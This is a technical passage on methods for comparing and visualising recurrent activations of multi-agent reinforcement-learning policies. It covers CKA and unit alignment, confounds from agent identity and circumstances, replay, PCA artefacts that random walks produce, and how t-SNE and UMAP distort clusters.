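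Each row of one agent's recorded activations has to correspond to the same row of the other's. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) fits a map between two agents' activations from matched pairs of observations, such as the same position on a racing track drawn in two visual styles. *R3L* (2024) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for a shared set of reference observations, so that all networks use the same coordinates. Both then connect the input layers of one agent to the decision layers of another. This is a demanding test of the alignment, because the combined agent should play badly if the alignment is poor.

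A rotation preserves distances, so it can't make two very different networks match. A general linear map can usually match any two tables of activations perfectly when there are fewer recorded moments than units. Researchers should therefore fit either kind of map on some episodes and check it on others.

Alignment also limits which traits a researcher can look for. Suppose every bold player has a unit that stays at a high value throughout the game. Researchers usually subtract each network's average before aligning, which removes this constant. Without the subtraction, the rotation may turn it in any direction. After alignment, researchers can still compare how each network distinguishes one situation from another, but not where its activations lie overall.

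Another remedy is to avoid matching units altogether. For each network, $K_X = XX^\top$ is a table of how similar its activations are at every pair of moments. Reordering or rotating the units leaves this table unchanged. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, subtracts each unit's average and compares two such tables:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle}{\|K_X\|\,\|K_Y\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The score runs from 0 to 1, and players A and B score 1. For ten players, the experimenter can use the 45 scores to check whether the 20 pairs of the same type score higher than the 25 mixed pairs.

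CKA also requires row $i$ of both tables to come from the same input. Keshari instead matched rows only by timestep when comparing activations from training levels with activations from unseen levels. In the game fruitbot, the score for one network design was 0.26. Comparing training levels with training levels gave 0.25, and shuffling the rows of one table reduced both scores to 0.04. The score therefore reflected the time in the episode and had little to do with whether the agent had trained on the levels.

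Small samples can make the CKA score too high or too low. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the standard version reports similarity between random tables when units far outnumber samples, and recommends a corrected version. But according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular corrected version can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned networks when the researcher has sampled few inputs and few units. Having too few units is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since a researcher with a trained policy can save the activations of every unit. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists and proposes a related distance that can be estimated without bias.

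Even with unlimited data, two networks that hold the same information can get a low CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA is sensitive to duplicated and rescaled units, so a network that stores "near" in fifty units can score low against one that stores it in two. A high score shows similarity only on the sampled inputs.

A third remedy is to train one additional network to represent all the agents. In *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) feed test inputs to each recurrent network and train an encoder on the responses. On their hardest problem, identifying the exact task a network was trained on, this worked clearly better than encoding the weights.

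Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, use only recorded episodes. They train one network to predict actions from states, with 64 extra numbers that adjust its predictions. For a new episode, they freeze the network and change only the 64 numbers until the predictions fit, which places every player in the same 64-dimensional space. In the hardest version of a task with a simulated hopping robot, a probe identified the policy from these numbers every time, compared with 50% to 76% of the time for three other encoders. Each method had only two training runs. On chess games, the method did worse than an ordinary encoder of past moves.

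Like MOHBA, a common reader of this kind supports claims about behaviour and can miss differences in what the players remember.

### When the input contains an agent number

If all agents share one network, their units correspond and none of these remedies is necessary. But a shared network usually receives an agent number, and this creates the opposite problem. The number enters as a list with a 1 in the agent's own position and zeros elsewhere. For agent $i$, the first layer computes

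$$W o_t + u_i + b$$

before its nonlinearity, where $u_i$ is the column of weights attached to that agent's number. As *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the number and its weights are the only parts specific to one agent. Each agent's activations therefore receive a constant shift of their own. The random weights of an untrained network already produce such shifts. A probe that names the agent has recovered something the researcher put in.

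The control is to hold the observations fixed and change only the agent's number. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) does this for robots with different abilities. It attaches each robot's description in turn to the same observation and measures how much the action probabilities change. A researcher can record the activations in the same pass. If swapping the number changes the activations but not the actions, the separation between agents reflects only the label. If the actions change as well, the network has learned to treat the agents differently.

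Which agents group together can be more informative than whether they can be told apart. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), an encoder receives only the agent number, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to help predict the agent's next observation and reward. The encoder could give every agent a different vector even before training. But if agents with the same reward end up with vectors that are close together, training must have produced that grouping, because the agent numbers don't contain it.

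### Circumstances that pass for traits

Removing the agent number doesn't help if something else in the game identifies the agent. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of battles in which each agent controls one unit, long used the same unit types and starting positions in every episode of a map. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own number and the timestep. On several maps these agents won as often as agents with full observations, and the approach failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

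On such a map, "agent 3", "the unit that starts on the left" and "the unit that retreats at step ten" can all describe the same unit in every recording. If agent 3's activations form a cluster, no later analysis of those recordings can show whether the cluster reflects the agent's identity, its starting position or its behavior. Ellis and colleagues built a new version that randomizes the team and starting positions in each episode.

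Random teams remove one problem but produce their own clusters. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on battles with random teams. Their encoder compresses the state of the whole battle at each step and replaces the result with the nearest vector from a learned list. They add up these vectors over an episode and group the sums with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. In one task, the team could start with any of four combinations of units, such as three stalkers and two zealots. A plot of the sums had four branches, one for each combination. When the researchers asked for eight classes, each branch contained two.

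A single trained set of policies fought all of these battles, so the agents' own traits did not differ between branches. The clusters reflect real differences between the battles. Na and colleagues wanted this because their agents use the predicted class to choose suitable tactics. The vectors come from battle states rather than the policy's activations, but the activations of a policy that observes its allies would probably form similar branches. If a different team had played each combination, the same picture would have seemed to show four types of team.

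Differences in maps and teammates can also be mistaken for differences in agents' traits. A player recorded on a map full of walls will spend more time out of sight, and a player with a strong teammate will spend more time attacking.

### Recording every agent in every circumstance

A crossed design removes this confusion for anything the experimenter can set. Every agent plays on every map, from every starting position, in every role and with every teammate. Suppose a unit in the tag agent's memory has these average values:

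| | Open map | Walled map |
|---|---|---|
| Bold partner | 7 | 4 |
| Cautious partner | 6 | 3 |

If the experimenter had recorded bold partners only on the open map and cautious ones only on the walled map, the difference of 7 − 3 = 4 would have looked like an effect of boldness. The full table shows that the map accounts for 3 of that difference and the partner's type for 1. If the partner's type had made a difference on only one map, the experimenter would have to name that map in any claim about the trait.

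Ten players, four maps, two starting roles and four opponents make 320 combinations, or 1,600 episodes at five per combination. If that is too many, the experimenter can draw the circumstances at random for each episode, independently of the player, which balances them on average. Some circumstances cannot be combined with every player. A policy trained to control a unit that heals others may have no sensible way to control one that shoots, so the recordings can support a claim about healers but not about the agent apart from its role.

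Players in a crossed design still choose where they go, so bold players will come closer than cautious ones on every map. Kang and Narasimhan found this problem in public recordings of simulated robots, where beginner, medium and expert policies often visited different regions of the state space. Several encoders could identify a policy from the states it visited, without learning how it acted in them. Kang and Narasimhan therefore built harder tests that keep the policies the same but change which states or actions appear.

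### Replaying the same observations

Replay removes the remaining difference in what the agents observed. The experimenter saves the observations from an episode and feeds them, in order, to every policy. Each network updates its memory and computes action probabilities, but these don't affect the observations that follow. Any difference in the activations comes from the networks or, if the agents share a network, from the agent number.

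For separate networks, replay supplies the matched rows that rotation and CKA require. It also allows a simpler comparison at the output, where "step back" means the same thing for every player. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) defines the distance between two policies over a set $O$ of observations as

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\big)$$

where $W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution over actions into the other. This formula is for policies that react to the current observation. With a recurrent policy, the experimenter has to replay the whole sequence up to each moment. The agents also need the same kinds of observations and actions.

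Replay works well for studying an agent's own traits. For a partner's traits, it can remove too much variation, because fixing the whole history also fixes a network's memory vectors. It is still useful for comparing how two networks represent their partners. The experimenter can replay the 200 tag episodes through both networks and see which one's activations separate bold and cautious partners more.

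Replay also puts policies in situations they would have avoided. If a recording shows a bold player walking up to the chaser, a cautious policy in the replay keeps getting closer, even though it would have turned away at step ten. By step thirty, its memory vector reflects a situation it may never have met in training. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that a policy trained to act well only along its own best paths is likely to overfit to them and unlikely to generalise to other states. The cautious policy's activations may differ from the bold player's simply because it was never trained in such situations.

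The experimenter can measure how foreign a recording is by checking the probability the replayed policy gives to the recorded actions. If the original player gave each of its actions a probability of 0.8 and the replayed policy gives each 0.4, then after 20 steps the replayed policy is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less likely to have produced the sequence. Activation differences early in the replay, before this ratio has grown large, are more trustworthy than later ones.

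The result therefore depends on whose episodes are replayed. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses CKA to compare checkpoints of robot-control models that learn a series of tasks. The final checkpoint generated all the recordings for normal conditions, while each task's own checkpoint generated those for altered conditions. The paper acknowledges that this is a significant difference between the conditions. *Graph-SND* (2026) measures the distance between policies on observations pooled from all the agents, which treats the agents equally. It helps to report results on each policy's own recordings separately from results on other agents' recordings, since an average could hide a difference that appears only on the latter.

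Each network has to begin the replay with its own starting memory, because a memory vector saved from one network is meaningless in another. The starting memory isn't always zero, since Schlegel and colleagues let training adjust it. If only part of an episode is available, the network needs some steps to build up its memory before its activations are recorded. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, calls this a "burn-in" period. Burn-in can't restore what the agent saw before the available part of the episode, such as a partner's early behaviour. Some networks also receive their own previous action as input. In a replay, that input should be the recorded action, because the next observation followed from it.

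### A recording checklist

Before recording:

- Write down whose trait the claim concerns, and which circumstances could produce the same separation.
- List everything in the observation that identifies the agent, including its number, unit type, colour and starting position.
- Choose checkpoints with equal training, and train several runs of each design. Don't select runs by how clear their pictures look.
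- Use the action rule from training, or record under both rules.
- Cross agents with maps, starting positions, roles and teammates, or draw these at random for each episode.

For every episode, save:

- the agent, training run, checkpoint and random seed;
- the map, starting position, role, teammates and opponents;
- the full sequence of observations, actions and action probabilities, so that a replay is possible later;
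- every recurrent layer, with both parts of an LSTM's memory, at the same point in each update;
- the timestep, the transient states and any steps on which the agent could not act.

Before comparing agents:

- Keep the vectors from every step, even if the analysis will use averages.
- Pool raw activations only if one network produced them.
- For separate networks, replay the same sequences and check any alignment on episodes that played no part in fitting it.
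- For a shared network with agent numbers, repeat the replay with the numbers swapped.
- Record an untrained copy of each network on the same observations.

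## Principal component analysis and the shapes that time produces

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest common way to reduce each recording from 128 numbers to two so that the experimenter can plot it. It finds the two directions along which the recordings vary most and uses each recording's position along them as its coordinates.

### How the method works

The experimenter first centres the data by subtracting each unit's average over all the recordings from its activations. Subtracting each episode's own average instead would be a mistake here, because it would also remove any trace of the partner's boldness that stays constant within an episode.

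The second step is to compute the covariance matrix. If the $n$ centred vectors are the rows of a table $X$, this matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $C$ holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how much two units rise and fall together. The variance of the recordings along any direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top C v$.

The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, which means that

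$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$$

where the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$. Dividing $\lambda_k$ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's share of the variance, which papers call "explained variance".

For example, suppose a memory vector has two units. Both rise as the agent moves to the right of the map, while a bold partner raises the first unit and lowers the second. The covariance matrix might be

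$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 12 \\ 12 & 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, has variance 25 and tracks position. The second, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, has variance 1 and tracks the partner. The first therefore explains 25/26, or 96%, of the variance.

The scale of each unit's values affects PCA. If the second unit's values were ten times larger, the first component would point almost entirely along that unit. Many researchers therefore divide each unit by its standard deviation before running PCA. *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026), a primer on PCA for brain recordings, advises against doing this automatically, because differences in amplitude can be meaningful. In the two-unit example, both units already have variance 13, so dividing would not change the components or their shares. Dividing by the standard deviation gives individual units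 equal variance, but the trait lies in a combination of units.

Hadid and colleagues also point out that the sign of a component is arbitrary, so it means nothing that bold partners appear on the left. If the experimenter ran PCA separately on games with bold partners and games with cautious partners, each plot would have its own axes, and the two plots would not be comparable.

### A trait hidden in the third component

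Suppose that, in the space of the tag agent's 128 units, its position on the map accounts for a variance of 25 along one direction, and time in the episode accounts for a variance of 16 along another. The partner's type is represented along a third direction, where the activation vectors have coordinates close to +1 for bold partners and −1 for cautious ones, giving a variance of about 1. Each of the other 125 directions has a variance of 0.02. The directions are perpendicular, and the three properties are uncorrelated in the recordings.

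| Component | Variance | Share of total | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 56.2% | Position |
| 2 | 16 | 36.0% | Time in the episode |
| 3 | 1 | 2.2% | Partner's type |
| 4 to 128 | 0.02 each | 5.6% together | Nothing known |

The first two components explain 92% of the variance, but the bold and cautious partners are completely mixed in a plot of them. The third component separates the two groups almost perfectly. If the vectors scatter around +1 and −1 with a variance of 0.02, the same as in the leftover directions, each group has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the group means are 14 standard deviations apart. A common rule, keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance, would discard the third component here and lose the trait.

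The policy may still depend heavily on this small direction. Suppose its score for the action "step back" is 0.1 times the position coordinate plus 3 times the trait coordinate. The position coordinate has a standard deviation of 5, so it typically moves the score by 0.5. Changing the partner from cautious to bold moves the score by 6. PCA uses only the recorded activations, so it cannot account for these weights.

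The opposite error is to name a component after a trait that the network doesn't represent. A second agent has no direction for the partner's type, but it retreats to the right of the map when bold partners come close. Its position coordinate averages +3 in games with bold partners and −3 in games with cautious ones, with a variance of 16 around each average. The total variance is 16 + 3² = 25, as before, so position is again the first component. This time the colours partly separate along it, and guessing the partner's type from its sign is right about 77% of the time. An experimenter might well call it the "boldness component", although among vectors recorded at the same position it contains no information about the partner.

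Time can be a confounder in the same way. If games with bold partners ended early, nearly all the activation vectors from late timesteps would come from games with cautious partners, and a component that tracked time would seem to track caution.

Even a component that tracks the trait reveals little on its own about how the trait is distributed. PCA depends only on the covariance matrix, and *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows that a single cloud, a mixture of clouds and the outline of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components. In tag, partners of two distinct types could produce the same third component as partners who vary smoothly from cautious to bold. A histogram of the scores on that component would distinguish the two cases.

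### Why random movement produces arcs

Memory vectors tend to change gradually from step to step, and PCA turns gradual change into regular curves, even when the change is random.

The clearest proof comes from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They wanted to understand plots of a network's weights over the course of training, but the mathematics applies to any random walk, a sequence in which

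$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is a random step in $d$ dimensions, independent of the earlier steps. Put the $n$ positions in the rows of a table $X$ and the steps in the rows of a table $R$. Each position is the sum of the steps so far, so $X = LR$, where $L$ has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above. Let $A$ be the matrix that subtracts the average. The table of similarities between every pair of timesteps is then

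$$(ALR)(ALR)^\top = A L\,(R R^\top)\,L^\top A$$

This table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, and its eigenvectors give the walk's scores on each component. If there are many more dimensions than steps, independent steps are almost perpendicular to one another. $RR^\top$ is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the table is close to a multiple of $ALL^\top A$. That matrix does not depend on the data, so every long random walk gives nearly the same PCA result.

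For large $n$, the eigenvectors are cosine waves:

$$\text{score}_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

On the same scale the eigenvalues add up to about $n^2/6$, so component $k$ explains a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

(The paper divides by the total before centring and then rescales the shares to add up to 1, which gives the same formula.) The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match for both the curves and the shares. Because the first two components explain 76% of the variance in a random walk, a high share in two components is not evidence of meaningful structure.

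The first component is half a cosine wave, so it moves steadily from one end of its range to the other. The second is a full wave, which goes down and comes back. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives an arch-shaped parabola. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself and forms a loop. The two moments at the crossing are far apart on the first component, so the walk has not returned to an earlier point.

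An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the purposeful drunkard*, shows how few dimensions a random walk needs to look orderly after PCA. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, but one with 250 points in 25 dimensions already looks orderly, and in 500 dimensions the path is a smooth arc. A tag episode, with 200 steps in 128 dimensions, is well within the range where arcs can appear. The essay also describes similar curves in plots of activations from layer to layer. These had been interpreted as one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and fades, but a random walk produces both patterns.

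Unlike a random walk, a memory vector can forget. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a walk that loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its current value at each step:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

The components are still waves, but the variance is spread more evenly among them. Over 1,000 steps, the curves look like those of an ordinary random walk when $\alpha$ is 0.0001, begin to change visibly at 0.001 and are unrecognisable at 0.1. The effect depends on how long the memory lasts compared with the episode. In a 200-step game of tag, the change would begin at around $\alpha = 0.005$, so an agent that forgets much faster than that is unlikely to produce clean arcs from random movement alone.

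### Other sources of false oscillations

Dyer and Kording were commenting on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which shows that wave-shaped components also arise without random steps, from data that are merely smooth in time or space and from signals shifted in time relative to one another. If the similarity between two moments depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors of the table of similarities are approximately waves, whatever the signal represents.

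Shifts work differently. The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers many neurons that respond to one event with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a small shift $\tau_i$. To a first approximation, neuron $i$ has the activity

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

where $z'$ is the rate of change of $z$. PCA finds two components, one for the signal and one for its rate of change, although there was only one signal. Plotted against each other, they form a closed loop. In that paper the shifts come from recording neurons in different sessions. A researcher can record all of a policy's units at once, but some units may respond to a touch in tag a few steps later than others. The resulting loop would reflect a real delay inside the network. It would not mean that the agent's memory goes through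 a repeating cycle.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, reports that in phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. It argues that the components it found are meaningful partly because they depart from this pattern, for example by separating even from odd numbers of protons. Methods designed to detect rotations don't avoid the problem. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that one of them, jPCA, finds rotations in data that have none.

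An arc can still coincide with a real change in the network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to follow networks over training and finds a turning point in the curves. The paper warns that a random walk would also produce turning points, and treats this one as meaningful only because the networks' error on a different kind of data changed direction at the same time.

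### How noise can look like learning about a partner

The random-walk result also shows how an experimenter could mistake pure noise for a partner trait. Suppose the tag agent's memory vector follows a random walk from zero and carries no information about the partner. At each timestep, the experimenter averages the vectors from the 100 episodes with bold partners and, separately, those from the 100 with cautious partners, then runs PCA on the two average paths together.

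An average of random walks is also a random walk. Reading the bold path backwards from step 200 to zero, then the cautious path forwards from zero to step 200, gives a single random walk of 400 steps. Its first principal component therefore runs from the end of one path to the end of the other, with the shared starting point in the middle. The plot shows an orange and a blue curve that start together and move steadily apart, as they would if the agent were gradually inferring what kind of partner it had.

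Splitting the episodes into two groups at random would produce the same picture, so a random split is a quick check on any plot of this kind. Plotting the episodes separately also helps, because independent walks do not all drift in the same direction.

### Controls for time and position

The easiest control is to colour the plot by time and by position before colouring it by the trait. In the 128-unit example, this immediately identifies the first two components. Time is especially suspect because variables that change slowly often dominate the leading components. In brain recordings, *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* found that components with more variance changed more slowly.

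The next control is to regress each unit's activation on position and time, subtract the prediction, and run PCA again on the residuals. In the example, this removes variances of 25 and 16 and leaves a total of 3.5. The partner's type is now the first component, with 29% of the remaining variance.

Regressing out position can remove part of the trait. The second agent represented its partner's type and also retreated from bold partners, so its position partly predicted the type, and a simple regression removed 36% of the trait's variance. Estimating the effect of position from differences within each partner's games, where the type is constant, avoids this. Regression can also leave some of the effect of position in the data, because a straight line cannot fit a unit that is active only near walls. Subtracting a separate average for each region of the map and each part of the episode fixes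 most such cases.

To test whether smoothness alone could explain a result, the experimenter needs surrogate data, which are artificial recordings that change as gradually as the real ones but contain no trait. The forgetting walk above is one way to generate them.

1. Estimate $\alpha$ for each component from the real episodes, along with the size of the random steps.
2. Generate 200 artificial episodes of 200 steps, all starting from zero, and give each one the partner label of a real episode.
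3. Run the whole analysis on them, including any averaging, and record how far apart the two types appear.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the artificial separation is at least as large as the real one.

Another method, which keeps more of the original rhythm, splits each unit's activity into waves of different frequencies, keeps their sizes and shifts their timing at random, using the same shifts for every unit. This preserves each unit's correlation with its own past and the correlations between units. But it assumes that the activity's statistical properties stay the same throughout the episode, which is doubtful for a memory vector that starts at zero.

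Shuffling the timesteps is not a substitute. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the real eigenvalues with those of resampled data whose correlations have been destroyed. A random walk would easily pass that test, because its positions at neighbouring timesteps are correlated and shuffling removes that correlation. Even the better surrogates can rule out only smoothness as an explanation. The second agent would pass a test against them, because its position differs between bold and cautious partners.

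Finally, the experimenter should report components beyond the second, with each one's share of the variance and its correlation with time, position and the trait. Examining more components makes a coincidence more likely. If the ten partners' averages on a component fall in random order, all five bold partners land on one side of all five cautious ones with probability 1 in 126, so about one of the 125 leftover components will separate the two groups by luck. A gap as wide as the one in the example would still stand out, but a narrow one needs a check on new partners. The experimenter could choose the component using six partners and test it on the other four, although two bold and two cautious partners will fall in the predicted order by luck one time in six.

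## What t-SNE and UMAP preserve and what they invent

In the 128-unit example, the partner's type accounted for only 2.2% of the variance, and a two-component PCA plot mixed the colours completely. Many researchers use t-SNE or UMAP instead. These methods ignore variance and place the points so that each vector's nearest neighbours in 128 dimensions stay near it in the plot.

t-SNE and UMAP would probably separate the colours in that example. Noise in the 125 remaining directions adds about 125 × 2 × 0.02 = 5 to the squared distance between any two vectors, and a difference in partner type adds another 4. Two vectors from nearly the same position and time are therefore at a squared distance of about 5 if their partners are of the same type and about 9 if they aren't. If the recordings cover positions and times densely enough, almost all of a vector's nearest neighbours share its partner type,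 so a plot that preserves neighbourhoods also separates the types.

The price is that most other features of the picture, such as the distance between two clusters, no longer have a fixed meaning.

### How t-SNE places the points

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It first converts distances between the recorded vectors $x_i$ into affinities, numbers that are large for close neighbours:

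$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

For each vector $i$, these affinities add up to 1. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly they fall with distance, and t-SNE chooses a separate width for each vector. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Formally, it is $2^{H_i}$, where

$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

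If 30 neighbours have equal affinities and all other vectors have zero affinity, the perplexity is 30. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the perplexity matches the user's setting, so $\sigma_i$ is small where vectors are crowded and large where they are sparse. *Preserving global structure*, part of the documentation for the t-SNE implementation openTSNE, describes perplexity as a trade-off in which low values emphasise local structure.

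Averaging the two directions gives one affinity per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ vectors. The points $y_i$ in the picture have affinities of their own:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Starting from some initial layout, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

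$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, because the pair then has a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$. A pair with a tiny $p_{ij}$ adds almost nothing at any distance. It matters only because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1, so placing many unrelated points close together lowers the $q_{ij}$ of true neighbours. Unrelated points therefore have to be apart, but how far apart makes little difference.

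The formula for $q_{ij}$ falls with distance much more slowly than the one for $p_{j|i}$. With $\sigma_i = 1$, the exponential drops to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of 3.0, while $1/(1+r^2)$ takes until 9.9. To match a small affinity, t-SNE has to put the points much farther apart than they were in the original space, which produces the white space between clusters.

t-SNE makes similarity fall more slowly with distance in the plane than in the original space because two dimensions have too little room to preserve all the original distances. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, describe ten well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far from one another. PCA makes the clusters overlap in the plane. t-SNE separates them but places some in a ring around others, although no cluster was more central than the rest in the original space.

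### How UMAP places the points

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) starts with a graph that connects each vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where the user sets $k$ through the parameter n_neighbors. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its neighbour $j$ and $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest one, the connection has the weight

$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\, d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

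UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$, which is 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then combines the two directed weights into $w_{ij} = w_{j|i} + w_{i|j} - w_{j|i}w_{i|j}$.

In the picture, two points have the similarity

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

and UMAP moves them to reduce

$$-\sum_{i \neq j}\Big[w_{ij}\log s_{ij} + (1-w_{ij})\log(1-s_{ij})\Big]$$

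The first term pulls connected points together and the second pushes unconnected points apart. To save time, the algorithm applies the push only to a random sample of pairs. A second parameter, min_dist, determines $a$ and $b$, which control how tightly points can pack. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

A small value of UMAP's n_neighbors setting captures fine detail but tends to break the graph into pieces, while a large value captures the overall shape but blurs the detail. McInnes and colleagues tested small values on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no structure, and UMAP arranged the random gaps and clumps into apparent structure. They compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars, and note that the effect weakens with more data.

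### Size, gaps and position

Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point's surroundings, both methods remove most differences in density. Suppose the vectors from games with bold partners form one group, those from games with cautious partners form another far away, and the bold group is ten times as spread out. Each $\sigma_i$ in the bold group will be ten times larger, so the two groups will look about equally large. An experimenter therefore can't tell from cluster size whether the agent's memory varies more with one type of partner. *InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining such pictures, also points out that the axes have no interpretation.

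The width of a gap depends on the settings. Take 200 vectors, one from each tag episode, and suppose that any two from the same type of partner are exactly 1 apart and any two from different types exactly 3 apart. (This needs a network with at least 199 units.) By symmetry, every vector has the same $\sigma$, and the affinity between types is smaller than the affinity within a type by the factor

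$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{3^2-1^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this simple case, t-SNE can match the affinities perfectly by putting all the bold points in one spot and all the cautious points in another, at a distance $g$ for which $1/(1+g^2) = w$. At a perplexity of 120, $w$ is 0.05 and the gap is 4.4. At 156, $w$ is 0.2 and the gap is 2. Each vector has 99 equally close neighbours, so for any perplexity below 99 the affinity between types is zero. No finite gap is then wide enough, and the two groups keep moving apart until the algorithm stops.

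| Feature | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a cluster | Spread along the two plotted components | Mostly the number of points | Mostly the number of points, and min_dist |
| Width of a gap | Difference along the plotted components | Varies with perplexity; a wide gap can come from weak clusters | Varies with n_neighbors, min_dist and the connections between the clusters |
| Position of a cluster | Its average on the two components | Depends heavily on the initial layout | Depends heavily on the initial layout |
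| Axes | Directions in activation space | No meaning | No meaning |

### Strong and weak clusters can give the same picture

Yang and colleagues used the silhouette coefficient as one of the scores for their partner clusters. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the coefficient is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. For the 200 vectors, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so it is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$, which indicates strong clusters.

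Now add 100 to every squared distance. The distance within a type becomes √101 = 10.05, the distance between types becomes √109 = 10.44, and the silhouette drops to about 0.04. But in the formula for $p_{j|i}$,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2+100}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{100}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

and the first factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. All the affinities stay the same. Since t-SNE uses nothing else from the data, it produces the same picture, with each type in a single spot and a silhouette of 1.

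Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove this in general in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Any clustered dataset with a positive silhouette has an "impostor" whose silhouette is as close to zero as one likes and which has exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. They build the impostor by shrinking all the distances and then adding a constant to their squares. When they did this with measurements of 2,638 cells, the t-SNE plots of the original and the impostor were almost indistinguishable.

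The impostor's clusters are weak but real. Adding a constant keeps the order of the distances, so each vector's nearest neighbours are still of its own type. But the plot no longer shows how large the difference between types is relative to the other variation in the data. In the example, the partner's type accounts for about 80% of the variance in the original data and about 4% in the impostor. An experimenter who concludes from a wide gap that the partner's type dominates the agent's memory could overestimate its share of the variance by a factor of nearly twenty.

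This invariance can also help when many units carry independent noise, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE largely ignores that added amount, so it could find the trait that PCA missed at the start of this section.

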